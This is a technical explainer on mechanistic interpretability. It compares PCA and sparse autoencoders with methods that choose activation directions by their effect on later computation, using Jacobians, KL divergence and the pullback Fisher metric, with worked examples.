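# Choosing a basis for neural network activations by its effect on later computation

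## What an activation basis is, and what variance and sparsity leave out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out. They usually start by splitting its internal state into pieces small enough to study one at a time. The common methods choose these pieces from the internal state alone, by finding the patterns that vary most or that allow a compact description. A smaller family of methods chooses them by their effect on later computation, on the view that a piece with no such effect explains very little.

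### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list, or vector, that the network holds at one layer for one position in the input. In a language model, the positions are tokens (words or fragments of words). Each activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use.

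Most current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through a shared running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. Its input is $h'_\ell$, the stream plus the attention result. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. A contribution stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

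Single coordinates, or neurons, are the obvious pieces to study, but many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. This makes them harder to label than, for example, a neuron that is large when the text mentions the colour blue, is near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards blue things when raised. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, so each neuron's value depends on several features. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough dimensions for every feature.

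Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinates from other directions. No such function acts on the residual stream itself. In the idealised theory, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a network with identical outputs but entirely different coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that the coordinates are somewhat special in practice, and provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which normalises each dimension separately during training. This effect of the optimiser seems a poor reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean something.

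A basis is a set of directions, one for each dimension in use, that together describe an activation by its coordinate along each direction. If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, each coordinate is the dot product of the activation with that direction. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2005) gives the example of a point at (2, 2) on the usual axes, which has coordinates $(2\sqrt{2}, 0)$ on axes turned by 45 degrees. The point is the same, and no information is lost. Since every basis describes the activation completely, we need a further criterion to prefer one over another. The same is true of a dictionary, which has more directions than there are dimensions but uses only a few of them on any one input. A "unit" is any single direction, from a basis or a dictionary, that someone proposes as a part of the network's computation.

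### The criterion in principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes variance as its criterion. The recipe is to collect many activations, subtract their mean, and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together. The variance along a direction $w$ of length one is $w^\top \Sigma w$. Maximising it under the length constraint gives the condition

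$$\Sigma w = \lambda w,$$

so the best direction is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The next component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on until the dimensions run out.

Shalizi (2015), in *Principal Components Analysis*, derives the same directions by minimizing squared error. Projecting a centred activation $x$ onto $w$ leaves a squared error of $\lVert x\rVert^2 - (w\cdot x)^2$. Only the second term depends on $w$, so minimizing the average error is the same as maximizing the variance along $w$. The top $q$ components give the $q$-dimensional summary with the least squared error.

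This derivation uses only $\Sigma$, which is computed from the activations. The user has to assume that variance indicates importance. Shlens explicitly assumes, along with linearity and perpendicular components, that large variances mark the interesting dynamics and small ones mark noise. This is sensible for his running example, a ball on a spring filmed by badly placed cameras, where a direction with very little variance is probably camera jitter. It is less obviously sensible for activations, because the network computes them exactly, without measurement noise, and the next layer can multiply a small coordinate by a large weight.

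### The criterion in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the squared error but gives up the perpendicular directions and the limit on their number. It is a small network with two parts. An encoder turns the activation $a$ into a long list $z$ of non-negative strengths, and a decoder adds up dictionary directions in those strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = D^\top z + b_d.$$

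ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of $z$, together with its row of $D$, is one latent. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the standard training loss as

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

and call an SAE trained this way local, because it only has to reproduce the activations of its own layer. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of all latents, multiplied by a constant $\phi$ that sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

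Researchers want to keep the average number of active latents per position, called L0, low. They penalise the sum of strengths instead because a count has zero derivative almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate, so SAEs usually hold every direction at length one. Another common design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

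The squared error carries PCA's preference for variance over into the SAE. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, make this explicit by splitting the unexplained fraction of variance along the first principal component. If that component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$u_{\text{total}} = w_1\,u_1 + (1-w_1)\,u_{\text{rest}},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_{\text{rest}}$ are the fractions of variance that the SAE misses along the component and everywhere else. Put in $w_1 = 0.99$, a perfect $u_1 = 0$ and $u_{\text{rest}} = 1/3$. The SAE then explains about 99.7% of the variance while losing a third of everything outside a single direction. Whether that is a good trade depends entirely on which of the two the network uses, and the loss has no term for that.

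The sparsity penalty also ignores a latent's effect on later computation. A latent that decides the next word and a latent that changes nothing receive the same penalty if their strengths are the same. Braun and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own direction. Reconstruction would be perfect, with one active latent per input, but the dictionary would be a list of the data. The labels that people attach to latents don't measure this effect either, since they typically come from reading the inputs on which a latent is strongest. Evidence of this kind can identify what a latent appears to represent, but *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that it does not show how modifying the latent affects the rest of the model.

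Two networks could have identical first six layers but completely different later layers. On the same data, PCA at layer six would return the same directions for both, and so would a local SAE trained from the same initialization. But a direction that the later layers of one network depend on may have no effect on those of the other.

### Variance without effect, and effect without variance

A direction can vary widely although no later computation uses it, or vary very little and still change the output a great deal. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives an example of both, in response to statisticians' habit of discarding low-variance components before fitting a prediction. The task is to predict the height of the cloud base over an airport from the surface temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the surface air would be saturated.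 These rise and fall together, so PCA finds a high-variance component close to their sum and a low-variance component close to their difference. But cloud height depends on humidity, which the difference measures. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, with sea-surface temperature as a third variable, the difference accounted for 0.4% of the total variation and was easily the most important predictor.

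In a network, the later layers take the place of the cloud. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $a_1$ with standard deviation 10 and $a_2$ with standard deviation 0.1, and suppose the next layer computes

$$y = 0\cdot a_1 + 50\cdot a_2.$$

PCA ranks $a_1$ first, with 99.99% of the variance. Deleting $a_1$ ruins the reconstruction but does not change $y$. Deleting $a_2$ causes a reconstruction error of only one part in ten thousand, but it makes $y$ constant, where before $y$ had a standard deviation of 5.

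It is not hard to see how a direction like $a_1$ could come about in a transformer. Later layers see the residual stream only through their weight matrices. Suppose an early layer writes something that the next layer uses and nothing after that needs. Since nothing has to erase it, it can sit in the stream to the end, along a direction that all the remaining matrices map to zero. (It is not perfectly inert even then, because transformers rescale the stream by its overall size before each layer reads it, and a large unread component shrinks the others.)

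Homomorphic encryption is the extreme case. It lets a computer do arbitrary calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the computation is orderly even though every intermediate state looks scrambled. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it in *Representation biases* to show that a system need not hold the quantities it computes with in any straightforward format. They add that such schemes are too slow for many practical purposes, which may hint at why learned networks tend towards simpler formats. The example shows only what is possible, and it probably doesn't describe any language model.

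For someone who uses PCA or a local SAE, the argument shows that variance can be a poor guide to function, but not that it usually is. Training shapes the early layers through their effect on the final loss, so one would expect much of the variance in an activation to affect later computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, grant that easily found signals do play a causal role in behaviour. Braun and colleagues similarly concede that if activations were built from a small, finite set of features that the network really uses, an SAE that minimises squared error would find them. They worry about a dictionary of limited size, where directions that reduce squared error compete for places with directions that matter for later computation. Lampinen and colleagues also observe that many analyses,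 not just these two methods, favour high-variance features, sometimes without stating it.

We could ignore variance by whitening the activations, that is, rescaling them until the variance is one in every direction. This would put $a_1$ and $a_2$ on an equal footing, but it would do the same for every direction that barely varies and has no effect on later computation. Lampinen and colleagues warn that many components of a representation are noise; in a network whose output depends on two numbers read linearly from its last layer, all but two dimensions of that layer must be irrelevant to behaviour. In the example above, $a_2$ mattered because its standard deviation of 0.1 was multiplied by a weight of 50. If $a_2$ had never varied, the large weight would not have mattered. We want to measure functional importance, which is how much a unit matters to what the network computes downstream on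 the inputs it usually gets. Downstream means in later layers, up to and including the output and the loss.

### Measuring an effect

Derivatives are one way to measure an activation's effect on later computation. The gradient of a single later number, such as the loss, lists its derivatives with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Each derivative is the rate at which the number changes when that coordinate changes very slightly. For several later numbers, the gradients form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of later number $i$ with respect to activation coordinate $j$. In the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$, the Jacobian is the single row (0, 50). In a real network, the Jacobian differs from input to input, and it is exact only for infinitesimal changes.

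The alternative is to make a large change by ablation, which means removing a unit's value, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average, and measuring what changes downstream. For an SAE latent, Delisle and Tan set its strength to zero in the reconstruction and record how much worse the model's predictions become than with the full reconstruction.

"Worse" needs a scale. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, and its cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. The loss increase is the rise in this number when a reconstruction replaces the original activation. KL divergence leaves the actual text out and compares two predictions with each other:

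$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the original model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives about 0.51, so the order matters.

Choosing units by their effect still requires several decisions, including which effect to count and whether to rotate the basis or build a dictionary. The effect could be a change in the next layer, the final prediction or the loss, and it could come from nudging a unit slightly or removing it entirely. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) chose a rotated and rescaled basis, using the Jacobian to align it with the next layer. They acknowledge that a network with more features than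 dimensions would call for a dictionary, which would make the description more complicated.

The construction also has to include the effect on later computation. It can do this through a matrix averaged over data and solved in one step, or through a training loss. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues, for example, use a loss that compares the model's output before and after the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The last decision is how to test the result. A dictionary trained to keep the KL divergence low can be expected to do well on loss increase, so a convincing test has to measure something that the training did not already optimise.

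## Deciding what counts as a downstream effect and measuring it

Different directions can matter for the next layer's activations, the model's prediction and the loss, so anyone who measures a downstream effect has to choose which of the three to use.

### The next layer, the prediction or the loss

The effect on the next layer takes the least computation to measure. If $J$ is the Jacobian from one layer to the next, a small change $d$ in the activation moves the next layer by about $Jd$, with squared length $d^\top J^\top J d$. This measure suits an analysis of how neighbouring layers interact. But ordinary length weights all directions in the next layer equally, so the problem with PCA and local SAEs recurs one layer later.

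The loss is what training minimises, and one backward pass gives its gradient. However, the loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. An ablation that swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens doesn't change the loss, although the KL divergence between the predictions is 0.42. Changes in loss can also be positive or negative, so a unit that helps on half the inputs and hurts on the other half can have a large effect on each input but an average effect of zero.

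The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions detects both cases because it compares all the probabilities and is never negative. It also counts changes that don't affect how well the model predicts text. This seems right for describing what a network computes, though someone who wants to explain why the network performs well might prefer the loss.

### The KL divergence of a small change

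Computing the KL divergence exactly requires running the network again with each change made. For small changes, a formula approximates it for all directions at once.

Let $y$ be the final vector of the residual stream after the last normalisation. The unembedding matrix $W$ turns it into one score per token, the logits $z = Wy$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. With $A(z) = \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, this means that $\log p_i = z_i - A(z)$. If a change adds $\Delta z$ to the logits, putting this into the definition of the divergence gives

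$$\mathrm{KL} = A(z+\Delta z) - A(z) - p^\top \Delta z.$$

The gradient of $A$ is $p$, so the last term cancels the first-order part of the difference. The second derivatives of $A$ form the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To second order, therefore,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta z^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\Delta z = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\Delta z_j\Big)^2.$$

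This is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on it, and changing the logit of a very improbable token has almost none.

Now let $J$ be the Jacobian from the activation all the way to $y$. A small change $d$ in the activation changes the logits by about $WJd$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = J^\top H J, \qquad H = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W.$$

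*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this for intermediate layers to steer models, which means changing their behaviour by adding vectors to their activations. $H$ is the Fisher information of the prediction, a standard measure of how quickly a probability distribution changes with its parameters. Multiplying $H$ by $J$ on both sides "pulls it back" to an earlier layer, so this literature calls $G$ a pullback Fisher metric.

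The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when $d = 0$, so its gradient there is zero. Any first-order measure of an activation's effect on the whole prediction would therefore be zero, as *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The network's second derivatives drop out for the same reason, so $G$ is the exact matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at $d = 0$, even though it needs only first derivatives of the network.

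A model with two tokens shows how small "small" has to be. Let their probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1, and raise the first logit by 0.1. The formula gives 0.00045, against an exact divergence of 0.00044. For a change of 3, the formula gives 0.405 whether the logit goes up or down, but the exact values are 0.20 for up and 0.77 for down. The weights in the formula come from the original prediction, and a large change alters the prediction along the way. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives the exact expression,

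$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\Delta z^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_t)-p_tp_t^\top\big)\Delta z\;dt,$$

where $p_t$ is the prediction after a fraction $t$ of the logit change. If $p_t$ hardly moves, the integral reduces to the formula with one half. This deals only with the softmax; the layers in between are also nonlinear, and they add an error of their own.

One can build $G$ backwards through the network. Writing $J_\ell$ for the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$, Wang and colleagues use the chain rule to get

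$$G_\ell = J_\ell^\top\, G_{\ell+1}\, J_\ell,$$

starting from $H$ at the final vector. The recursion also makes plain what the next-layer measure assumes. Replacing $G_{\ell+1}$ by the identity matrix leaves $J_\ell^\top J_\ell$, which is correct only if the rest of the network responds equally to every direction in layer $\ell+1$.

These formulas cover only the effect on a single prediction. In a transformer, an activation can also change the predictions at later positions through attention. A full account would require computing one matrix for each affected prediction and adding the matrices together.

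### Averaging over labels and inputs

Computing $J$ in full takes thousands of Jacobian products for every steering step in a model with 8 billion parameters, according to Wang and colleagues. Using the gradient of the loss takes less computation. If the label (the token that the loss treats as correct) is $y^*$, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_{y^*}$, where $e_{y^*}$ has a one for that token and zeros elsewhere. When the label is drawn at random using the model's own probabilities, the average of $(p-e_{y^*})(p-e_{y^*})^\top$ is exactly $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. So if $g$ is the gradient of this loss with respect to the activation, the average of $gg^\top$ is $G$. Each sampled label requires one backward pass.

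Computing the gradients with the token that actually came next in the training data gives the empirical Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) warns that, despite its name, this is not an empirical estimate of the Fisher matrix. Suppose again that a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With labels sampled from the model, the mean squared gradient on the first logit is 0.09. With true labels, it is 0.01 if the first token always comes next and 0.41 if it comes next only half the time. True labels therefore give extra weight to inputs that the model gets wrong. The two matrices agree on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, which training encourages but does not guarantee. The 2019 paper is about optimisation, where the gradients are with respect to weights, and in its example the empirical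 Fisher leads to worse updates than plain gradient descent. True labels are the right choice for measuring the effect on the loss itself.

$G$ belongs to one input, because both $J$ and $p$ do. A basis has to serve for all inputs, so it needs an average, the sensitivity matrix:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G\,\big].$$

For a unit vector $w$, $w^\top M w$ is the average squared response to a small change along $w$. The matrix to average is instead $J_\ell^\top J_\ell$ for the next layer and $gg^\top$, computed with true labels, for the loss. Averaging squares rather than the gradients themselves keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling.

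Averaging over inputs loses information about how a direction's effect varies between them. A direction with a squared response of 100 on one input in a hundred and zero on the others gets the same value as a direction with a squared response of 1 on every input. A dictionary that selects its latents separately for each input can use that input's own gradient, as the gradient-aware SAE in *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) does.

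The choice of inputs to average over also matters. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, learned steering updates from four "donor" prompts while trying to leave four reference prompts undisturbed. When the matrix was averaged over the reference prompts, the updates disturbed the continuations of those prompts about 3 to 6 times less, measured by KL divergence, than plain Euclidean updates with the same intended effect, and at least 2 times less than updates that used a matrix from the donor prompts. A sensitivity matrix computed on one kind of text may therefore work poorly on another.

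$M$ supplies only part of functional importance, because it ignores how far activations actually move along $w$.

### What gradients predict in GPT-2

Olmo and colleagues tested how well gradients predict the effect of realistically sized changes to activations. They added random vectors to GPT-2's activations and recorded the change in loss. (The vectors were added at the MLP outputs according to the text, but to the residual stream according to the figure caption.) The vectors' directions were uniformly random, and their lengths were spread evenly around a chosen mean. For each layer and mean length, they used rank correlation to compare two predictors of the change in loss, the vector's length and the gradient estimate $|g^\top d|$.

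A vector's length predicted the change only weakly. The gradient estimate generally did better, especially in later layers and for short vectors. A perturbation's effect could vary by as much as a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. Differences in length could hardly have had as large an effect, since the spread the paper describes implies that the longest vectors in each group were only about 14 times as long as the shortest.

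This matters for local SAEs, because their squared error penalises any two errors of equal length equally. Olmo and colleagues note that SAE errors tend to lie at the short end of the range they tested, where the gradient estimate works best, and they hypothesise that gradients are reliable there. That is plausible, but the experiment used random vectors, so the correlations may not hold for the errors of a trained SAE, which are not random.

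They also compared the derivative of the loss along different kinds of direction. From layer 3 onwards, the derivative was significantly larger along the difference between two real activations than along random directions, even when the random directions had the same covariance as real activations. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two of them is a combination of features, and the loss seems especially sensitive to such combinations.

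### Activation plateaus

A gradient describes how the network behaves very close to an activation, but the network can behave quite differently a little further away. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from near the start of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat area an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

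This control is needed because a KL curve starts flat in any network. Its first-order term is zero, so the curve begins like a parabola even if every layer is linear. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, avoid the problem by measuring how far the final layer's activation moves, arguing that KL plots tend to obscure the plateaus. On this measure, a plateau is a gentle, roughly straight slope followed by a sharp rise. For perturbations towards another real activation, the curve was steepest at an average distance of about 21, compared with a typical activation length of about 56.

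Giglemiani and colleagues then built synthetic activations out of SAE latents. They replaced each active latent with another that is active about equally often, and in some cases also preserved the angles between the strongest latent and the rest. Both kinds had weaker plateaus than real activations. The network evidently responds to some structure in real activations that the synthetic ones lack, even though their latents have realistic strengths.

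Heimersheim and Mendel explain the plateaus as error correction. If a network stores many features in superposition, it needs to suppress the noise from their interference before it builds up. A reader of their post objected that the results should follow without superposition if the model behaves correctly and represents features linearly. Heimersheim and Mendel also concede that the plateaus may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual inputs. They reported that moving towards other real activations leaves the plateau sooner than moving in random directions, but a later note expresses less confidence in this because of baseline effects that Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

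Plateaus also occur in models other than GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's in OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. When they went from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. The output changed almost linearly between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Untrained models showed no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

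The plateaus seem to form gradually. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, a write-up of a 2025 fellowship project on GPT-2 Large, found that each layer flattens them further and sharpens the boundary between them. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The MLPs' Jacobians were also much larger at the boundary than on either side.

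Removing a unit can therefore change the prediction completely if the removal crosses a boundary, even when the unit's derivative is small on a typical input. Ablation would detect this effect, but the gradient-based measure $G$ would not. The problem should be worse when more layers lie between the activation and the point of measurement. This favors the next-layer Jacobian, which should stay accurate over larger changes, although it doesn't measure whether those changes affect the rest of the network.

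### Measurements of the pullback Fisher metric

In 2026, researchers computed $G$ on real models and compared its predictions with measured changes in output. The two agree closely when the change $d$ to the activations is very small. Picozzi tested 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of the measured divergence to the predicted $\tfrac12 d^\top G d$ had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

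Removing a single SAE latent is a larger change, and the formula still worked well. Picozzi set latents of an SAE on Pythia-410M, a small open model, to zero in 303 interventions. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact KL divergence. The latent's activation size alone reached 0.896, much better than Olmo and colleagues' results for length might suggest. Their vectors pointed in random directions, whereas all the changes here were along 57 directions that an SAE had already learned. For ranking latents already in a dictionary, then, the metric improves on a simple measure that is already fairly good. These figures come from one SAE at one layer, and they don't show how the metric would rank directions that the SAE failed to learn.

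Replacing a whole token is too large a change for the formula. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) made 50 variants of each of 200 messages addressed to a fictional bank, replacing one token in each variant. They measured sensitivity at the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so the whole network lies between the change and the model's output. The effects predicted from the metric at the original message had a rank correlation with the actual effects of only 0.22 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.35 on GPT-2 small. On Qwen3, the plain distance between embeddings did about as well, at 0.21.

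Cavanagh and colleagues then added up the metric's predictions at six points along the straight line from the old embedding to the new one, which raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.94. On GPT-2, the predicted rate of change was about four times as large near the middle of the line as at its ends, as one would expect if the line crosses from one plateau to another. In one message to Qwen3, replacing "you" with "Vous" switched the whole reply to French, the largest effect of all 50 replacements. This replacement ranked 26th by the metric at the original message and second by the sum along the line.

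So the derivatives contain the information, but not all of it is at the starting point. Using them to predict the effect of a given replacement takes more computation than running the model once on the new message, which gives the exact answer, as Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge. They might be more useful in a method that builds a basis, which could compute gradients at several points between an activation and its ablated version to account for boundaries that a single gradient misses.

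Besides testing the accuracy of $G$, Wang and colleagues summarised its eigenvalues by an effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, it was between 3 and 6, although the approximation used for these models kept only 50 directions. On any one input, a small change in most directions would hardly affect the next token.

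They also tested whether this unevenness matters for steering, by changing verb endings (such as "run" to "runs") while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Replacing $G$ with the identity matrix made the median disturbance 1.3 times as large on GPT-2 small, and 1.8 and 2.5 times as large in the early and middle layers of the two bigger models. It made no significant difference in the deepest layers they tested in those models, which fits their finding that the metric is less uneven there.

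A local SAE's squared error also replaces $G$ with the identity matrix. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) describe this mismatch in *The Geometric Wall*, but their measurements use only ordinary distances. Wang and colleagues computed their low effective ranks one context at a time, so the ranks don't show that a short list of directions would be enough for every input. If each context is sensitive to a different handful of directions, the average $M$ could still need hundreds.

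## Rotating activations by variance and gradient together

A basis can order its directions by functional importance if it uses both PCA's covariance matrix, which measures how much activations vary, and the sensitivity matrix $M$, which measures how strongly later computation responds to changes in them. The resulting directions are, in effect, principal components weighted by gradients.

### Deriving the basis

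Let $x$ be an activation with the mean subtracted, and let $S$ be the covariance matrix. Suppose we keep only $r$ coordinates of $x$ and rebuild the activation from them. A projection matrix $P$ of rank $r$ describes both steps at once, so the network receives $Px$ in place of $x$, and the error is $(I-P)x$. For a small error $d$, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions is about half of $d^\top G d$. Leaving out the half, the average over inputs is

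$$\mathbb{E}\big[x^\top (I-P)^\top G\,(I-P)\,x\big].$$

Both $G$ and $x$ change from input to input, which makes this average awkward to minimise. The usual way out is to average them separately, which replaces $G$ by $M$ and $xx^\top$ by $S$:

$$L(P) = \mathrm{tr}\big[M\,(I-P)\,S\,(I-P)^\top\big].$$

This quantity has an exact minimum. Let $S^{1/2}$ be the symmetric matrix whose square is $S$, and likewise for $M^{1/2}$. Then $L(P)$ is the sum of the squared entries of

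$$M^{1/2}S^{1/2} - M^{1/2}PS^{1/2}.$$

The second matrix has rank at most $r$. The closest matrix of that rank to $M^{1/2}S^{1/2}$ keeps its $r$ largest singular values and drops the rest. The singular vectors we need are the eigenvectors of $S^{1/2}MS^{1/2}$:

$$S^{1/2} M S^{1/2}\, v_i = \lambda_i v_i, \qquad P = \sum_{i\le r} \varphi_i\psi_i^\top, \qquad \varphi_i = S^{1/2}v_i, \quad \psi_i = S^{-1/2}v_i.$$

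Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the effect that unit $i$ accounts for, and the minimum of $L(P)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) proves a version that works even if $S$ has no inverse.

Setting $M$ to the identity matrix gives PCA. Setting $S$ to the identity leaves the eigenvectors of $M$, whose leading directions span the active subspace, a term used in *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) and other engineering work. Both special cases depend on the units in which a network stores its activations. In a network without normalisation, an early layer could make some quantity a hundred times larger and the next layer could read it with a weight a hundred times smaller. The computation would be the same, but the quantity's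 variance would rise by a factor of 10,000 and its mean squared gradient would fall by the same factor. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ would not change under this rescaling or any other invertible linear change of coordinates.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, arrive at a similar pair of matrices by asking which of a network's weights can change without affecting its outputs. If activations never vary along a direction, the weights that read from it can change freely. If the later Jacobians are zero along a direction, the weights that write to it can change freely, at least to second order. The covariance matrix detects only the first kind of direction, so the sensitivity matrix is needed to detect the second.

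### Four directions ranked three ways

Suppose an activation has four uncorrelated coordinates and $M$ is diagonal. Then $S^{1/2}MS^{1/2}$ is also diagonal, and each eigenvalue is one coordinate's variance times its mean squared gradient.

| Direction | Variance | Mean squared gradient | Product | Share of variance | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 95% | 1% |
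| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 95% |
| C | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4% | 4% |
| D | 0.0001 | 25 | 0.0025 | under 0.001% | 0.2% |

If we can keep only one direction, ranking by variance picks A, which has 95% of the variance but only 1% of the effect. Ranking by gradient picks D, which has only 0.2% of the effect. Later layers are very sensitive to D, but activations hardly vary along it. Ranking by the product picks B, which is third by variance and second by gradient but has 95% of the effect.

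The gradient ranking does better with two directions, because it picks D and B, which together keep 95% of the effect. The variance ranking picks A and C, which keep 99% of the variance but still under 5% of the effect. How much the weighting matters therefore depends on how variance and sensitivity are related in a real network, and on how many directions one can keep.

### Reading and writing vectors

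The four-direction example is unusually tidy, since variance and sensitivity share the same axes. Suppose instead that an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and the output is $x_1 + x_2$. The gradient is (1, 1) on every input, so

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{1/2}MS^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

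The last matrix has eigenvalues 5 and 0, and the eigenvector for 5 points along (2, 1). Multiplying it by $S^{-1/2}$ gives a vector along (1, 1), and multiplying it by $S^{1/2}$ gives one along (4, 1). With suitable scaling, the best single unit turns the activation into

$$Px = (x_1 + x_2)\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output of $Px$ is again $x_1 + x_2$, so this one unit keeps the whole output. The first principal component is the $x_1$ axis. Projecting onto it reduces the output to $x_1$, whose variance is 4, or 80% of the full output's variance of 5.

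The unit has two vectors. Its reading vector $\psi$, here (1, 1), turns an activation into a single number, and its writing vector $\varphi$, here along (4, 1), turns that number back into an activation. In PCA the two vectors point in the same direction. SAEs also separate them, using a row of the encoder for reading and a dictionary direction for writing.

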